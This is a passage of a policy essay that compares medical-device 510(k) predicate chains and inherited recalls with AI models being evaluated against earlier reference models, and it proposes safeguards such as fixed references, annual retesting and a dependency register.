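A chain can also start from almost no public evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examines 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two predated the 1976 law, six had no summary in the FDA's database, and the other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results. The database had no published clinical data for any of the 11.

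### Devices descended from recalled ones

Kushal Kadakia and colleagues studied whether problems pass down the chain. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covers all 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) process that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious kind of recall, for faults with a high probability of serious harm or death.

The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44 percent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the same devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later ones, and 50 of the 104 had a descendant with a Class I recall. Devices whose predicate had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one later themselves (95 percent interval: 3.6 to 11.4).

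The 44 percent figure applies only to devices that had a serious recall themselves. Lefkovich and Rothenberg quote an estimate that about 4.3 percent of devices cite a recalled predicate, but the two studies may count recalls differently. The 6.4-fold difference is an association, and it may partly reflect differences in risk between kinds of device that matching did not remove.

Serious recalls are also rare. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found 11 Class I recalls among 3,194 devices, or 0.3 percent. If that were the normal rate, a 6.4-fold increase would bring it to about 2 percent. Most descendants of a recalled device would still have no serious recall, but a regulator with limited time would do well to check them first.

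A study that counts only Class I recalls may miss important failures. It would not count the recall of DePuy's ASR hip cups, for example, because the FDA put that recall in the less serious Class 2 (*Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, 2011).

Full testing does not guarantee safety either. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, reviewed 28,556 devices and found that 97 percent of those recalled had come through 510(k). But devices that went through premarket approval, which requires clinical data, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. Premarket approval is meant for the most dangerous devices, so these higher hazards don't show that comparison is the safer method. The 97 percent figure is also weak evidence against 510(k), since nearly all devices take that route.

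### Proposed reforms

In 2012, the head of the FDA's device centre said that the FDA had to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market. A manufacturer could therefore cite a device that its maker had withdrawn voluntarily. Joseph Ross of Yale told Medical Xpress (2023) that Congress would have to act to close this loophole.

Ardaugh and colleagues called for clinical trials of high-risk devices and supported a public registry of withdrawn devices listing the reasons for each withdrawal. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg went further and asked for randomised trials even under premarket approval. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) covers a companion study that found more recalls among devices with several predicates.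 The researchers favoured keeping the 510(k) process because it encourages innovation and competition, but adding guidance for devices with riskier characteristics.

The Code is stricter than the US rule on withdrawn products. If P's maker withdrew it because of a safety problem, that would be a reasonable ground for concern, even if no regulator ordered the withdrawal. But a company may give a different reason. DePuy cited "declining demand" when it withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, a year before the worldwide recall. Providers often retire AI models because newer ones are cheaper or better, so an outsider could easily miss a withdrawal for safety reasons.

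### Limiting drift between AI models

The most direct remedy is to compare every new model with the first reference as well as the latest one. In the example, the third successor would almost certainly fail the comparison with P. Its provider would then bring in external evaluators, and if they found no serious problem, that model could become the new first reference. The provider must keep a working copy of P to make this comparison. This is easy with its own models, but a rival can shut down a closed model such as C at any time.

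A fixed reference can still become outdated. A provider might have judged P safe in 2025 using a weak harness that nobody would accept as a fair test two years later. References could therefore expire after a year unless the provider retests them with current methods. Signatories already have to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, so they could retest their references at the same time.

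Someone also has to know which models depend on which references. Each Model Report must justify the provider's choice of reference, so the AI Office could build a register of these dependencies from the reports it receives. If P failed, the AI Office could ask for checks on every model that depends on it, directly or through other models, including any from other companies. It could do this all at once, without waiting six months for each model in the chain.

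These precautions are more urgent for AI models because new versions follow one another quickly. The ASR XL's ancestry spans more than five decades. A provider that releases a new version every two months would reach its tenth successor in 20 months. If a fault took nine months to become evident, as it did with the hip in Australia, the provider would already have released four more versions.

Experience with an earlier model is also harder to apply to the next one. Two railway signals can work on similar lines in similar weather for decades, but a model's customers keep connecting it to new software and attackers keep changing their methods, so P's clean record from last year may come from conditions that no longer exist. Failure rates are harder to measure too. A hip registry records repeat operations and how many patients received each implant, while providers rarely publish how often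 their models were used without trouble.

When a chain fails, a provider that runs N on its own servers has one advantage over an implant maker. It can withdraw the model or tighten its filters without customers having to do anything. Makers of open-weight models can't do this.
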